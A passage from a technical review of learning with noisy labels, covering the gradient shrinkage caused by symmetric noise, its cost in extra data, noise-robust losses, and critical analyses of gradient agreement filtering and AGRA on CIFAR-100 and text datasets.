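A median can even bring back a limit of 50% that the data do not impose. Take many truck images with 60% symmetric noise and an untrained network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1. The gradient for the "truck" score is −0.9 for the 40% of images labelled "truck" and +0.1 for the rest. The mean is −0.3, so training on the mean raises the "truck" score, as it should. The median is +0.1. It is also +0.1 for the nine other classes, so training on the median lowers all ten scores equally and leaves the predictions unchanged. (A median taken over the average gradients of large batches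 suffers less from this problem, because the errors have already partly cancelled within each batch.)

Peng and Li (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied training spread over several machines, some of which have corrupted labels. They proved that the plain mean is more robust than the leading robust averages if the machines' data differ enough. Their setting differs from symmetric noise over a whole dataset, but their result also shows that protection against arbitrary corruption can be a poor choice against wrong labels.

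*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys what can be proved for two classes. A learner can succeed when labels are flipped at random at any rate below 50%. But if an adversary may replace both the example and its label in a randomly chosen share of cases, no learner can guarantee an error below ε once that share reaches ε/(1+ε), which is about 9% for a target error of 10%. In the proof, two candidate rules differ on only one kind of example, which makes up a share ε of the data. The adversary adds just enough copies of it with the opposite label to make both labels equally common, so the learner cannot tell which rule is right.

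Changing labels alone can also do great damage if the adversary chooses which labels to change. Diochnos constructs a case in which flipping slightly more than ε/2 of all labels forces an error of at least ε. The adversary picks a region containing about a fraction ε of the examples and flips just over half the labels in it, so most labels there are wrong. If chance decides which labels the adversary may flip, the standard guarantee for random flips still holds, because every label the adversary leaves alone helps the learner.

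### How symmetric noise shrinks the gradient

Most networks learn from gradients rather than by counting labels. The effect of symmetric noise on the average gradient follows from a short calculation. Let g(j) be the gradient on an image when its label is class j, and let y be the true class. Averaged over the possible labels, the gradient is

(1−η) g(y) + η/(K−1) × (the sum of g(j) over all wrong classes j).

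Adding the true class to the sum, and subtracting the same amount from the first term, turns this into

s g(y) + (1−s) ḡ, where s = 1 − ηK/(K−1)

and ḡ is the average of g(j) over all K labels. The first term is the clean gradient multiplied by s. The second does not depend on the true class at all. The factor s is 1 without noise and falls in a straight line to 0 at the identifiability limit. It is also the share of labels left untouched when a researcher injects the noise by redrawing labels from all K classes.

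For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to a class score, averaged over all K possible labels, is the predicted probability minus 1/K. This average is zero when the network gives every class the same probability, as an untrained network roughly does. At that stage, symmetric noise shortens the expected gradient without changing its direction.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, split the loss itself in the same way. They show that every loss is the sum of a part whose total over all labels is constant and a part that does not depend on the label, and that this split is unique up to constants. The second part of cross-entropy is flat near equal class scores.

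Once the network becomes more confident, the second term pulls its predictions back towards equal probabilities. The two terms balance when the true class has a probability of 1−η and every other class has η/(K−1). With ten classes and 50% noise, these values are 0.5 and about 0.056. The network is less confident than it would be with clean labels but still predicts the right class. Symmetric noise causes wrong predictions because a real dataset is finite, so the wrong labels do not cancel perfectly and the network can memorise them.

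### The cost in data

The gradient averaged over n examples differs from the expected gradient by a random error whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n. Label noise multiplies the useful part of the gradient by s. If the spread of the individual gradients stays the same, the ratio of the useful part to the random error is proportional to s√n, so keeping that ratio constant takes 1/s² times as many examples as with correct labels.

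| Wrong labels | 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 25 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 50% | no amount suffices | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 60% | past the limit | 9 | 6.4 |
| 75% | past the limit | 36 | 17 |
| 90% | past the limit | no amount suffices | 121 |

With 100 classes, the number of examples needed rises smoothly with the noise rate, with no jump at 50%. Compared with clean labels, a learner needs about 4 times as many examples at 50% noise, 6.4 times as many at 60% and 121 times as many at 90%. A small s also makes the average gradients of two batches less alike, which matters for methods that compare them.

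The weakest assumption in this idealised calculation is the constant spread. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives the average squared length of a gradient for a simple two-class model whose predicted probabilities match the clean labels. Random flips do not change this quantity for an example on which the model is undecided. If the model gives an example a probability of 0.99, however, the formula implies that flipping 25% of labels makes the quantity about 25 times as large. The constant spread is therefore a fair approximation early in training but a poor one later, when the true factor is probably higher than 1/s².

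The calculation also requires new examples. Training on the same 50,000 images more times adds no new labels and gives the network more time to memorise the old ones.

Even so, the calculation gives a rough idea of how much a method could gain. By this measure, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 with 90% symmetric noise are worth about 410 clean ones. Since 5,000 of them have the right label, a filter that removed every wrongly labeled image and no others would increase the effective amount of data about twelvefold. At 50% noise, the images are worth about 12,000 clean ones and 25,000 have the right label, so the same filter would only double the effective amount. Filtering can therefore help more at high noise rates, but it is also harder to do well there.

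The 1/s² rule has firmer support from statistics. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) measure how much of the evidence for the right class survives the noise on each image. They take the gap in noisy-label probability between the most likely label and each other label, divide it by the corresponding gap for clean labels, and keep the smallest ratio. If an image certainly belongs to the second of three classes and its noisy labels have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the smallest ratio is (0.6 − 0.3)/1 = 0.3. Under symmetric noise, the ratio is s for every image.

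Zhu and colleagues proved that if the ratio is above κ everywhere, the error a learner can guarantee exceeds the best possible error by at least an amount proportional to (1/κ)√(1/n). Keeping this amount constant takes 1/κ² times as many examples, which gives the 1/s² rule again. They also proved that minimising the number of mistakes on the noisy labels comes close to this bound, so no filter can guarantee much better results on all data. A filter can still help on particular data, for example if the images of each class are so similar that a wrong label stands out.

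The result also covers noise that depends on the image. On images whose most likely label is wrong, the ratio is zero, and more data of the same kind do not help. If such images make up a share ε of the data, a learner with only noisy labels cannot guarantee an excess error below ε(K−1)/K.

For two classes, s is 1 − 2η. As with noisy validation labels, this factor shrinks the measured difference between two classifiers but keeps their order. Diochnos derives from this how many examples are enough. If one of H candidate rules is correct, the learner can pick the candidate that disagrees with the fewest labels, and its error will be below ε with probability at least 1−δ if the number of examples is at least

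2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1−2η)²).

The noise rate η affects the bound only through the factor 1/(1−2η)², which is again 1/s². This factor makes the bound 25 times as large at 40% noise as without noise, and 100 times as large at 45%.

Even with enough data, a learner may be unable to learn from them in a reasonable time. A parity function, which indicates whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even, is easy to learn from clean labels. Diochnos notes that nobody knows an efficient way to learn it from randomly flipped labels, and several encryption schemes rely on there being none. Nothing suggests that learning from noisily labelled photographs is this hard, but a method can fail at noise rates well below the identifiability limit even when the dataset is large enough.

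### Losses that keep the right order under noise

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, asked which losses have the same best classifier with and without noise. They call a loss symmetric if, for any image and any prediction, its values over all K possible labels add up to the same constant C. If R is a classifier's expected loss on clean labels, its expected loss under symmetric noise is

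(1−η)R + η/(K−1) × (C−R) = sR + Cη/(K−1).

The second term is the same for every classifier, so as long as s is positive (η is below (K−1)/K), the classifier with the lowest loss on noisy labels also has the lowest loss on clean ones. This holds for any distribution of images and any set of classifiers.

Other kinds of noise require more:

| Noise | Condition on the noise | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
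| Symmetric | η below (K−1)/K | none |
| Rate varies by image, wrong labels spread evenly | rate below (K−1)/K for every image | the best classifier has zero clean loss |
| Depends on the true class | every wrong label less likely than the right one | the best classifier has zero clean loss, and no single loss exceeds C/(K−1) |

The theorem concerns the classifier with the lowest expected loss, which a learner could find only with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Ghosh and colleagues also prove a version for limited data, where the bound on the excess error grows in proportion to 1/s. The theorem's limit for ten classes is 90% noise, but in their CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained with mean absolute error, a symmetric loss, fell from 78.1% accuracy without noise to 53.3% at 60% noise. Networks trained with cross-entropy fell from 78.1% to 30.8%.

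Novello and Tonello show that cross-entropy can tolerate symmetric label noise. Many papers have concluded otherwise because cross-entropy is not a symmetric loss. Under symmetric noise, the probability of each label is s times its clean probability plus η/(K−1). A network that minimises expected cross-entropy reproduces these probabilities, and below the identifiability limit the most probable class is the same as with clean labels. Unlike the theorem on symmetric losses, this argument needs a network flexible enough to represent the probabilities.

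Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that networks whose estimated class probabilities converge to the true ones as the data grow will approach the best possible accuracy without any remedy for noise, provided the noise rate is below (K−1)/K for K classes. Remedies for symmetric noise are therefore useful because data are limited and training is imperfect, but they cannot raise this limit.

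In *rSDNet*, Jana and Ghosh (2026) propose a family of losses that give less weight to labels that the network assigns low probability. These losses are not symmetric, so the best classifier may change under noise. The resulting increase in expected clean loss is at most a constant times η/(K−1−Kη). With ten classes, this factor is 0.125 at 50% noise, 0.8 at 80% and 8.9 at 89%, and it grows to infinity as η approaches the 90% limit. The guarantee therefore becomes too weak to be useful shortly before the limit, but the bound does not show that accuracy falls at this rate.

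### Training with a hundred random labels for each right one

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how close ordinary training can get to the limit in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They kept every correctly labelled example and, for each one, added α examples with labels drawn at random from all K classes. In the usual benchmark, by contrast, raising the noise rate also reduces the number of correct labels.

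| Dataset and network | Random labels per right one | Share of all labels that are wrong | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4-layer convolutional | 100 | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 101-layer ResNet | 10 | 82% | 85% |
| ImageNet, 18-layer ResNet | 5 | 83% | 70% (top five) |

The ImageNet figure counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes. Some of the random labels in the MNIST data are right by chance, so the data contain about eight wrong labels for each right one, not a hundred. The noise rate is still less than one percentage point below the limit of 90%.

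The CIFAR-10 result is far above the 25% accuracy that Kurucu and colleagues found for plain cross-entropy at 80% symmetric noise. The two experiments differ in several ways, but much of the gap probably comes from the amount of data. A standard training set with 80% noise has 10,000 correct labels out of 50,000. The diluted set keeps all 50,000 original labels and adds 500,000 random ones.

Rolnick and colleagues mostly created the extra examples by repeating images with new labels. This might have made memorisation harder, because the same image then has several conflicting labels. To check, they trained on 2,500 correctly labelled MNIST images and took the noisy examples either from those same images or from the rest of the training set. The results were almost identical. But MNIST has only enough other images for about 23 noisy examples per correctly labelled one, so the check does not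 cover the highest noise levels.

In the same experiments, the network needed about 2,000 right labels to reach 90% accuracy on MNIST when each came with 10 random labels, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The total number of labels rose from 22,000 to 510,000, or about 23 times. In this set-up s is 1/(1+α), so the 1/s² rule predicts a similar increase of (51/11)², or about 21.5 times. Across all noise levels, the required number of right labels rose slightly faster than in proportion to α, while the rule predicts a rise in proportion to 1+α.

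Larger batches also made training more robust when Rolnick and colleagues compared sizes from 32 to 256 on MNIST. With 100 random labels for each right one, a batch of 128 contains on average little more than one example from the correctly labelled group. They then simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the noisy labels with their average effect on the loss, and accuracy no longer fell as α increased. This is good evidence that the harm came from random errors that had not cancelled rather than from the shorter gradient.

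Noisier labels also required a lower learning rate, which spreads learning over more batches. In the main experiments, the researchers chose the best of four learning rates for each noise level, so someone who kept the settings tuned for clean data would probably get worse results.

Their last experiment relevant to the limit used noise that favoured some wrong classes over others. With 20 noisy labels for each right one on MNIST, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one. It made little difference whether the favoured classes were easy or hard to confuse with the true one.

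## Gradient agreement filtering and its results from 0% to 75% wrong labels

Large batches make training more robust to random labels because many of the errors in a batch cancel. Gradient agreement filtering keeps the batches small instead, compares their gradients, and skips a training step if they disagree. Chaubard and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 with up to 75% wrong labels. Its advantage over ordinary training grew to 19 percentage points at 60% noise and then fell to 2 points at 75%. With 100 classes the identifiability limit is 99%, so the labels still contained plenty of information at the noise rate where the method had almost stopped helping.

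### One training step

Gradient agreement filtering is designed for training on several processors at once. Each processor takes a small group of examples, called a microbatch, and computes their average gradient (the micro-gradient). Ordinary parallel training averages all the micro-gradients and updates the network with the result.

Chaubard and colleagues first measured how well micro-gradients agree during ordinary training, using cosine distance, which is 0 for gradients in the same direction, 1 for gradients at right angles and 2 for opposite gradients. In ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-100, the distance was close to 1 very early and again late in training, when some values reached 1.1. On the human labels of CIFAR-100N, some values reached 1.6. The pattern also appeared in a much larger vision transformer, with 300 million parameters, trained on ImageNet.

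They suggest that early microbatches disagree about where in the network each feature should form. Late in training, when the network already fits nearly every label, disagreement means that at least one of the gradients leads towards memorising its own microbatch. In both cases they propose to skip the step. One step of their algorithm works like this:

1. Draw a batch at random and divide it into microbatches, one for each processor.
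2. Pick one microbatch at random. Its micro-gradient becomes the running sum g, and a counter c starts at 1.
3. Go through the other micro-gradients one by one. For each micro-gradient gᵢ, compute its cosine distance from the running sum, 1 − gᵢ·g/(‖gᵢ‖‖g‖).
4. If the distance is at most τ, a threshold chosen before training, add gᵢ to g and raise c by 1. Otherwise, ignore gᵢ.
5. If c is greater than 1, update the network with g/c. If c is still 1, skip the update and leave the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule as they were.

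Suppose τ is 0.97 and three microbatches give the gradients A = (5, 0), B = (−3, 4) and C = (3, 4). The distance is 0.4 between A and C, 0.72 between B and C, and 1.6 between A and B. C therefore agrees with both of the others, but A and B conflict. The update depends on the order in which the algorithm meets them:

| First | Second | Third | Update uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B: distance 1.6, ignored | C: distance 0.4, added | (4, 2) |
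| B | A: distance 1.6, ignored | C: distance 0.72, added | (0, 4) |
| C | A: distance 0.4, added | B: distance 1.18, ignored | (4, 2) |
| C | B: distance 0.72, added | A: distance 1, ignored | (0, 4) |

Ordinary averaging would give about (1.7, 2.7) in every case. The filter has two possible results for the same gradients, and they are 63 degrees apart.

The order also matters when the first micro-gradient is at right angles to all the others, because the algorithm then skips the update even if the others agree with each other. Chaubard and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They suggest starting from each micro-gradient in turn and using the sum that shows the most agreement, but they leave this to future work. The order doesn't affect their own experiments, which use only two microbatches, because the distance from A to B is the same as from B to A.

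### How much agreement the threshold demands

The idea for the threshold came from training ResNet18 on random pixels. The network memorised them, reaching 100% training accuracy. The distance between micro-gradients stayed above 0.96 throughout and above 0.99 after the very early steps. Chaubard and colleagues concluded that skipping every step with a distance above 0.99 should prevent a network from overfitting noise.

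The threshold that worked best with wrong labels was 0.97. This is lenient, since it only requires a cosine of at least 0.03, or an angle of at most 88.3 degrees. Two gradients of length one that just pass each consist of a shared part with a squared length of 0.03 and a private part with a squared length of 0.97. Averaging them leaves the shared part unchanged, while the two private parts, which are at right angles to each other, combine to a squared length of 0.97/2, or 0.485. The shared part then makes up 0.03/0.515, or about 6%, of the squared length of the update.

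Most of an update that barely passes the filter therefore still comes from directions present in only one microbatch's gradient. The filter does little to remove these directions from any single step, so if it reduces memorisation, it must do so by changing which steps are taken over a long run.

### Results on CIFAR-100

The main experiments used ResNet18 with two microbatches of 100 images, one from each class, so that both had the same mix of classes. Training ran for 500,000 steps, or 2,000 epochs at 200 images per step. For each setting, Chaubard and colleagues searched for the best τ from 0.95 to 1.05 in increments of 0.02. The comparison runs used τ = 2, which accepts every step and so amounts to ordinary averaging.

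| Wrong labels | Averaging | With filtering | Reported gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 63% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 58% | 61% | 3 |
| 15% | 53% | 60% | 7 |
| 20% | 50% | 58% | 8 |
| 30% | 40% | 54% | 14 |
| 40% | 38% | 53% | 15 |
| 50% | 33% | 48% | 15 |
| 60% | 20% | 39% | 19 |
| 75% | 11% | 13% | 2 |

(The accuracies are rounded, which is why the first row seems to show a gain of a whole point. For 60% noise, the text of the paper gives a gain of 18.4 points.)

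With 50% noise, ordinary training lost 29 points compared with clean labels, and filtered training lost about half as much, 15 points. But filtered training lost another 26 points between 60% and 75% noise, and most of its advantage over ordinary training disappeared.

The table doesn't report the spread between repeated runs, so a gain of 0.2 points could easily be chance, and even the 2-point gain at 75% is hard to interpret. The gains at the noise rates in between are too large and too regular to be chance. The design also lists noise rates of 80% and 90%, but the table stops at 75%, so it is unclear from the published results whether filtering becomes worse than averaging at higher rates.

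The best threshold τ was 0.97 at every noise rate above zero. Without noise it was 1, which is not on the grid the paper describes. Chaubard and colleagues plot accuracy against the threshold only for 5% noise. At that rate, the benefit of filtering shrank as they raised τ above 0.97 and let more steps through.

### What the filter removes

With two microbatches, the method either uses the average of both gradients or skips the update, so it cannot drop just one microbatch or a single example. At 50% noise, a microbatch of 100 images contains about 50 wrong labels, and rarely fewer than 40 or more than 60. A step that passes the filter therefore contains close to 100 wrong labels out of 200. The filter may favour steps with fewer wrong labels, but probably only by a few.

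So the benefit cannot come from picking out clean examples. A more likely source is timing. While the network is still learning the right labels, the clean examples in both microbatches pull in partly the same direction, and steps pass. Once the less aligned wrong examples supply most of the gradient, the distance approaches 1 and the filter blocks most updates. If this is right, the method works like a form of early stopping that nobody has to time. (Since distances are also high at the very start, the filter probably skips many early steps too, which would slow training down.)

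The training curves on CIFAR-100N, where 40.2% of the labels are wrong, fit this explanation. Chaubard and colleagues used a ResNet34 for these runs. Ordinary training reached 100% training accuracy by 150,000 steps, but validation accuracy was stuck at 52.1%. With filtering, training accuracy was 59.6% after 600,000 steps, and validation accuracy was 61.4% and still rising slowly.

They take the closeness of the training accuracy (59.6%) and validation accuracy (61.4%) as a sign that the filtered network did not overfit. But 40% of the training labels are wrong and the validation labels are presumably clean, so the two figures measure different things. If the network classified training images as well as new ones, it would match 61.4% of the correct labels, which are 59.8% of the total. That would account for only 37% of all training labels. To reach 59.6%, it would also have to reproduce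 more than half of the annotators' mistakes. It seems more likely that the network memorised many training images, perhaps mostly correctly labelled ones, where memorisation does little harm.

### Why agreement could run out past half

A simplified calculation suggests why the method might fail somewhere above 50% noise. In this calculation, each micro-gradient is the sum of a shared part, identical for both microbatches, and a random part of its own. The random parts are assumed to be equally long and perpendicular to each other and to the shared part. The cosine between the micro-gradients is then the squared length of the shared part divided by the squared length of either micro-gradient. For clean labels, this ratio is called c.

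Symmetric noise multiplies the shared part by s = 1 − ηK/(K−1), the factor by which it shortens the expected gradient, and therefore multiplies its squared length by s². If the random parts keep their length, the expected cosine becomes

s²c / (s²c + 1 − c).

The table uses c = 0.10, an assumption with some empirical support. The peak alignment that Chatterjee and Zielinski measured for ResNet-50 on ImageNet implies a cosine of about 0.07 between the average gradients of two groups of 100 images.

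The actual cosine also varies from step to step because each microbatch contains different images. The last column is calculated on the assumption that this variation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Wrong labels | Expected cosine | Steps with a cosine of at least 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | nearly all |
| 30% | 0.051 | 98% |
| 40% | 0.038 | 79% |
| 50% | 0.026 | 36% |
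| 60% | 0.017 | 10% |
| 75% | 0.006 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.001 | 0.2% |

A threshold of τ = 0.97 requires a cosine of at least 0.03, and the expected cosine drops below that at about 47% noise. Training can continue beyond this point only because some steps pass the threshold by chance. Out of 500,000 steps, about 180,000 would pass at 50% noise, 48,000 at 60% and fewer than 5,000 at 75%.

The search included looser thresholds, but accuracy at 75% noise was still only 13%. This is probably because the filter also has to block steps that only memorise, for which the expected cosine is about zero. In the example, the cosine for useful steps averages 2.6 standard deviations above zero at 50% noise, 1.7 at 60% and 0.6 at 75%. At 75%, the two kinds of step overlap so much that a threshold strict enough to block the memorising steps would block nearly all the useful ones too. Chaubard and colleagues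 suggest a threshold that adapts during training, which could follow changes in the average cosine but would not remove the overlap.

The numbers depend heavily on the assumed standard deviation. If the random parts were spread evenly over all 11 million parameters of ResNet18, the standard deviation would be about 0.0003, and almost no step would pass above 47% noise. Real gradients vary mostly along far fewer directions, which makes chance agreement more common. The distances measured on CIFAR-100 reach 1.1, which corresponds to a cosine as low as −0.1, so the variation is at times much larger than 0.01.

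The other assumptions are also rough and hold best early in training. Once the network is confident, wrong labels produce large gradients, which lengthen the random parts and lower the cosine further. The clean cosine c also changes during training. The calculation makes a collapse between 50% and 75% noise plausible, but it does not prove that the collapse happened for this reason. Counting the steps that pass the filter at each noise rate would test this directly, but the paper does not report those counts.

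If the explanation is right, the failure at 75% depends on microbatch size. Averaging over more images shrinks the random parts of the gradients and leaves the shared part unchanged. Microbatches would need about 600 images each for their gradients to agree as well at 75% noise as those of 100-image microbatches do at 40%. Chaubard and colleagues report no such experiment at high symmetric noise.

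### Larger microbatches

Chaubard and colleagues varied the microbatch size on CIFAR-100N from 100 to 500 images. Filtering helped at every size, but less as the microbatches grew. At 100 images, it raised validation accuracy from 52.1% to 61.4%. Ordinary training did best at 200, so the gain over the best ordinary run is probably a little smaller than 9.3 points. They recommend using small microbatches with the method, although the usual practice is to fill each processor's memory.

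The range of thresholds they searched weakens this conclusion. Gradients from larger microbatches agree more, so the filter needs a stricter threshold to block the same share of steps. The best value of τ was 0.97 for microbatches of 100 and 0.95 for all larger ones, and 0.95 was the strictest value they tried. By the calculation above, microbatches of 500 would need a threshold of about 0.87 to be filtered as strictly as microbatches of 100 are at 0.97. Part of the decline may therefore come from a filter that was too loose, and a wider search could find a different best microbatch size.

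They also claimed, from the same results, that filtering reaches better accuracy with an order of magnitude less computation. That may be true of each step, since the filtered runs used smaller batches than some of the ordinary runs they outperformed. It does not follow for the whole run, because a step that the filter blocks takes nearly as much computation as any other. The processors have to compute the gradients before comparing them. At 200 images per step, the 600,000 steps on CIFAR-100N amount to 2,400 epochs. Wei and colleagues trained a network of the same depth on the same labels for 100 epochs, and their plain cross-entropy baseline reached 55.5% accuracy, compared with 52.1% for ordinary training in the filtering experiments.

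### The baseline and early stopping

The baseline on clean labels is weak too. Ordinary training reached 62% on CIFAR-100, while Wei and colleagues reached 76.7% with the deeper ResNet-34 and standard data augmentation, which alters the training images slightly each time they are used. The description of the filtering experiments doesn't mention augmentation. If none was used, that could account for much of the difference. Augmentation also makes individual images harder to memorise, so a training set-up that included it might already provide some of the filter's benefit.

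The *DivideMix* experiments of Li and colleagues are a closer comparison because they also used an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. They report results for plain cross-entropy at its best epoch and averaged over the last ten epochs. Their stated noise rates of 50% and 80% correspond to 49.5% and 79.2% wrong labels.

| Training | About 50% wrong | 75% wrong | 79% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, Chaubard and colleagues | 33% | 11% | not reported |
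| Filtering, Chaubard and colleagues | 48% | 13% | not reported |
| Plain cross-entropy, last epochs, Li and colleagues | 37.3% | not tested | 8.8% |
| Plain cross-entropy, best epoch, Li and colleagues | 46.7% | not tested | 19.9% |

At 50% noise, stopping ordinary training at its best epoch gave almost the same accuracy as filtering. At 79% noise, it clearly outperformed filtering at 75%. The best-epoch scores are slightly too high, and the two groups used different training settings. Even so, the table suggests that much of the 15-point gain at 50% noise comes from avoiding the late decline in accuracy, as the timing explanation predicts. A baseline with early stopping would have tested this directly.

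The comparison also suggests that the data did not cause filtering's failure at 75%, since plain training can reach almost 20% accuracy with even more wrong labels. *DivideMix*'s own results are stronger evidence. Using the same noise definition as the filtering experiments, Li and colleagues report 72.0% accuracy at 60% noise and 60.0% at 80%, while filtering reached 39% at 60% noise and 13% at 75%.

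### Comparison with other methods on human labels

Chaubard and colleagues compared filtering with averaging, but not with other methods for noisy labels. They argue that many of those methods require a lot of compute because they train two networks. Their CIFAR-100N score can still be compared with published scores, since other researchers have tested many methods on the same labels.

Wei and colleagues tested plain cross-entropy and 20 methods for handling wrong labels, nearly all of them on ResNet-34. Birrell and Ebrahimi added a score for their own objective, combined with two networks and other common techniques. The most recent scores come from *XMix* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a method that looks for clean labels among images with similar features.

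| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-100N | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, baseline for filtering | 52.1% | Chaubard and colleagues |
| Plain cross-entropy | 55.5% | Wei and colleagues |
| Early-learning regularisation | 58.9% | Wei and colleagues |
| Co-teaching | 60.4% | Wei and colleagues |
| Gradient agreement filtering | 61.4% | Chaubard and colleagues |
| CAL | 61.7% | Wei and colleagues |
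| Early-learning regularisation with two networks and mixed images | 66.7% | Wei and colleagues |
| DivideMix | 71.1% | Wei and colleagues |
| Birrell and Ebrahimi's objective with extras | 72.3% | Birrell and Ebrahimi |
| ProMix | 73.8% | Li, Lu and colleagues |
| XMix | 74.2% | Li, Lu and colleagues |
| Learning with structural labels | 74.5% | Li, Lu and colleagues |

Filtering scores higher than 15 of the 20 remedies that Wei and colleagues tested, which is respectable for a method that needs only one network and one extra setting. It scores about 10 points below DivideMix and 13 below the best result in the table.

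Some differences in set-up favoured filtering and others favoured the other methods. The filtering run had a weaker baseline, so the same filter might score higher with data augmentation. But it also ran for far more epochs and was tuned on the validation data. XMix used an image encoder already trained on other images, an advantage that neither filtering nor DivideMix had. None of these differences seems likely to explain a 10-point gap, though nobody has run the methods under the same conditions.

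The filter also seems to help less with human errors than with random ones. The gain was 15 points at 40% symmetric noise, but 9.3 points on CIFAR-100N, which has nearly the same noise rate. The two experiments used networks of different depths, which may explain part of the difference. But common human mistakes, such as labelling snakes as worms, can also produce gradients that point in similar directions, as happens under asymmetric noise. If the same mistake occurs in both microbatches, it raises their agreement and makes the step more likely to pass the filter.

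### Replication

No independent replication of these results or direct successor to the method seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, although one published under a different name would be easy to miss. Other developers can run the code, which is available through PyPI, a public repository of Python software. In the package description, PyPI's *Gradient Agreement Filtering (GAF)*, the developers write that the method "outperforms in all cases" and nearly removes the need for a validation set. The published experiments support neither claim, because they cover only two sets of labels for the same images and relied on validation accuracy to choose the threshold and to decide when to lower the learning rate.

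A separate single-machine implementation on PyPI, *Gradient Agreement Filtering*, compares the gradients of individual examples instead of microbatches. It keeps the default threshold of 0.97, although the gradients of two single examples normally agree far less than two gradients each averaged over 100 examples. Its list of unfinished tasks still includes replicating the CIFAR results.

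## Comparing the gradients of single examples

With two microbatches of 100 images each, gradient agreement filtering can only accept or reject all 200 images together. Other methods treat each example separately, or even each coordinate of its gradient. They compare each example's gradient with the gradients of other examples from the same noisy dataset, and remove or weaken the parts that disagree. This works only if the other gradients point in the right direction on average, even though many of those examples are also mislabeled.

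### Dropping examples that oppose a second batch

Sedova, Zellinger and Roth (2023), in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Adaptive Gradient-Based Outlier Removal*, introduced a method called AGRA. Before each update, AGRA draws a second batch of the same size from the same training set and computes its average gradient r. It then takes each example in the first batch, computes the example's own gradient gᵢ, and measures the cosine

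gᵢ·r / (‖gᵢ‖‖r‖).

If the cosine is zero or negative, AGRA leaves the example out of this update. The example stays in the training set and may pass the test in a later epoch.

An optional version of AGRA can also relabel examples. The user names one alternative label in advance, such as "not spam" in spam detection, and AGRA also computes the example's gradient under that label. If the alternative's cosine is positive and higher than the original's, AGRA uses the alternative label for this update. If neither cosine is positive, AGRA drops the example. Sedova and colleagues tried this version on two spam datasets, and dropping examples without relabeling gave the best results on both.

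They describe r as the change expected from mostly clean data, "assuming that the overall noise rate is not too high". They give no figure for "too high", and their highest known noise rate on images is 20%.

At that rate on CIFAR-10, AGRA raised accuracy from 82.4% to 83.6%, the same as the classifier reached with correct labels. But the wrong labels had lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. The classifier was linear and trained on features from a ResNet-50, and with roughly 20,000 weights it had little capacity to memorise 50,000 images. The noise was also non-uniform, since the recipe excludes 60% of the possible confusions between classes.

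The 83.6% is also the best result among four variants of AGRA. With ordinary cross-entropy and a randomly drawn comparison batch, AGRA reached 82.2%, slightly less than training without a filter. It outperformed unfiltered training when the researchers balanced the classes in the comparison batch (83.1%), computed the compared gradients from a loss based on the F1 score (83.5%), or did both (83.6%).

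The other image dataset, CheXpert, consists of chest X-rays whose labels a program extracted from radiology reports. The number of wrong training labels is unknown. AGRA raised the area under the ROC curve on this dataset from 82.7% to 83.9%. This metric measures how well the classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones.

Only their text datasets, which were labeled by keyword rules, have higher noise rates. The last column gives the share of the loss caused by wrong labels that AGRA recovered.

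| Dataset | Classes | Wrong labels | No filter | AGRA | Correct labels | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments | 2 | 18.8% | 87.4 | 93.9 | 94.8 | 88% |
| SMS messages | 2 | 31.9% | 71.7 | 87.7 | 95.4 | 68% |
| Yorùbá news topics | 7 | 42.3% | 44.6 | 46.9 | 57.3 | 18% |
| TREC questions | 6 | 48.2% | 58.7 | 63.6 | 89.5 | 16% |
| Hausa news topics | 5 | 50.6% | 39.7 | 46.2 | 78.5 | 17% |

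Scores are accuracy for YouTube and TREC and F1 for the rest. The datasets differ in many ways besides their noise rates, so the table does not prove that noise caused the decline, but the decline is consistent with the stated assumption.

Sedova and colleagues also checked which YouTube comments AGRA dropped. It kept many wrongly labelled comments and dropped many correctly labelled ones, and in some runs most of its decisions were wrong. AGRA still beat nearly every other method on this dataset. The researchers conclude that a wrongly labelled example can be useful at some stages of training. A simpler explanation may follow from what the comparison gradient measures.

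### Does a noisy batch point the right way?

Early in training, symmetric noise multiplies the expected gradient by s = 1 − ηK/(K−1), where η is the fraction of wrong labels and K is the number of classes. This reverses the gradient's direction only when s is negative. With 100 classes, s is still 0.39 at 60% wrong labels and 0.24 at 75%, so the comparison gradient still points in the right direction on average. With two classes and 60% wrong labels, s is −0.2, so on average the comparison gradient points in exactly the wrong direction. AGRA would then tend to keep the wrong examples and drop the clean ones, and a larger comparison batch would make it do so more consistently.

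The number of classes also affects the direction of mislabeled examples' gradients. In an untrained network, the gradients for all K possible labels of an image add up to roughly zero, so the average gradient over the wrong labels is about −1/(K−1) times the gradient for the right one. With two classes, a mislabeled example's gradient points opposite to a clean one's, and zero is the natural threshold for separating them. With 100 classes, the two gradients are almost at right angles, so about half of the mislabeled examples have a positive cosine by chance.

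The comparison gradient also contains random error. The calculation for gradient agreement filtering used an assumed cosine of 0.10 between the average gradients of two clean groups of 100 images, with chance variation of 0.01. Under the same assumptions, a single clean image has a cosine of about 0.01 with the average of 100 others. The table shows what AGRA's rule would do early in training with a comparison batch of 100.

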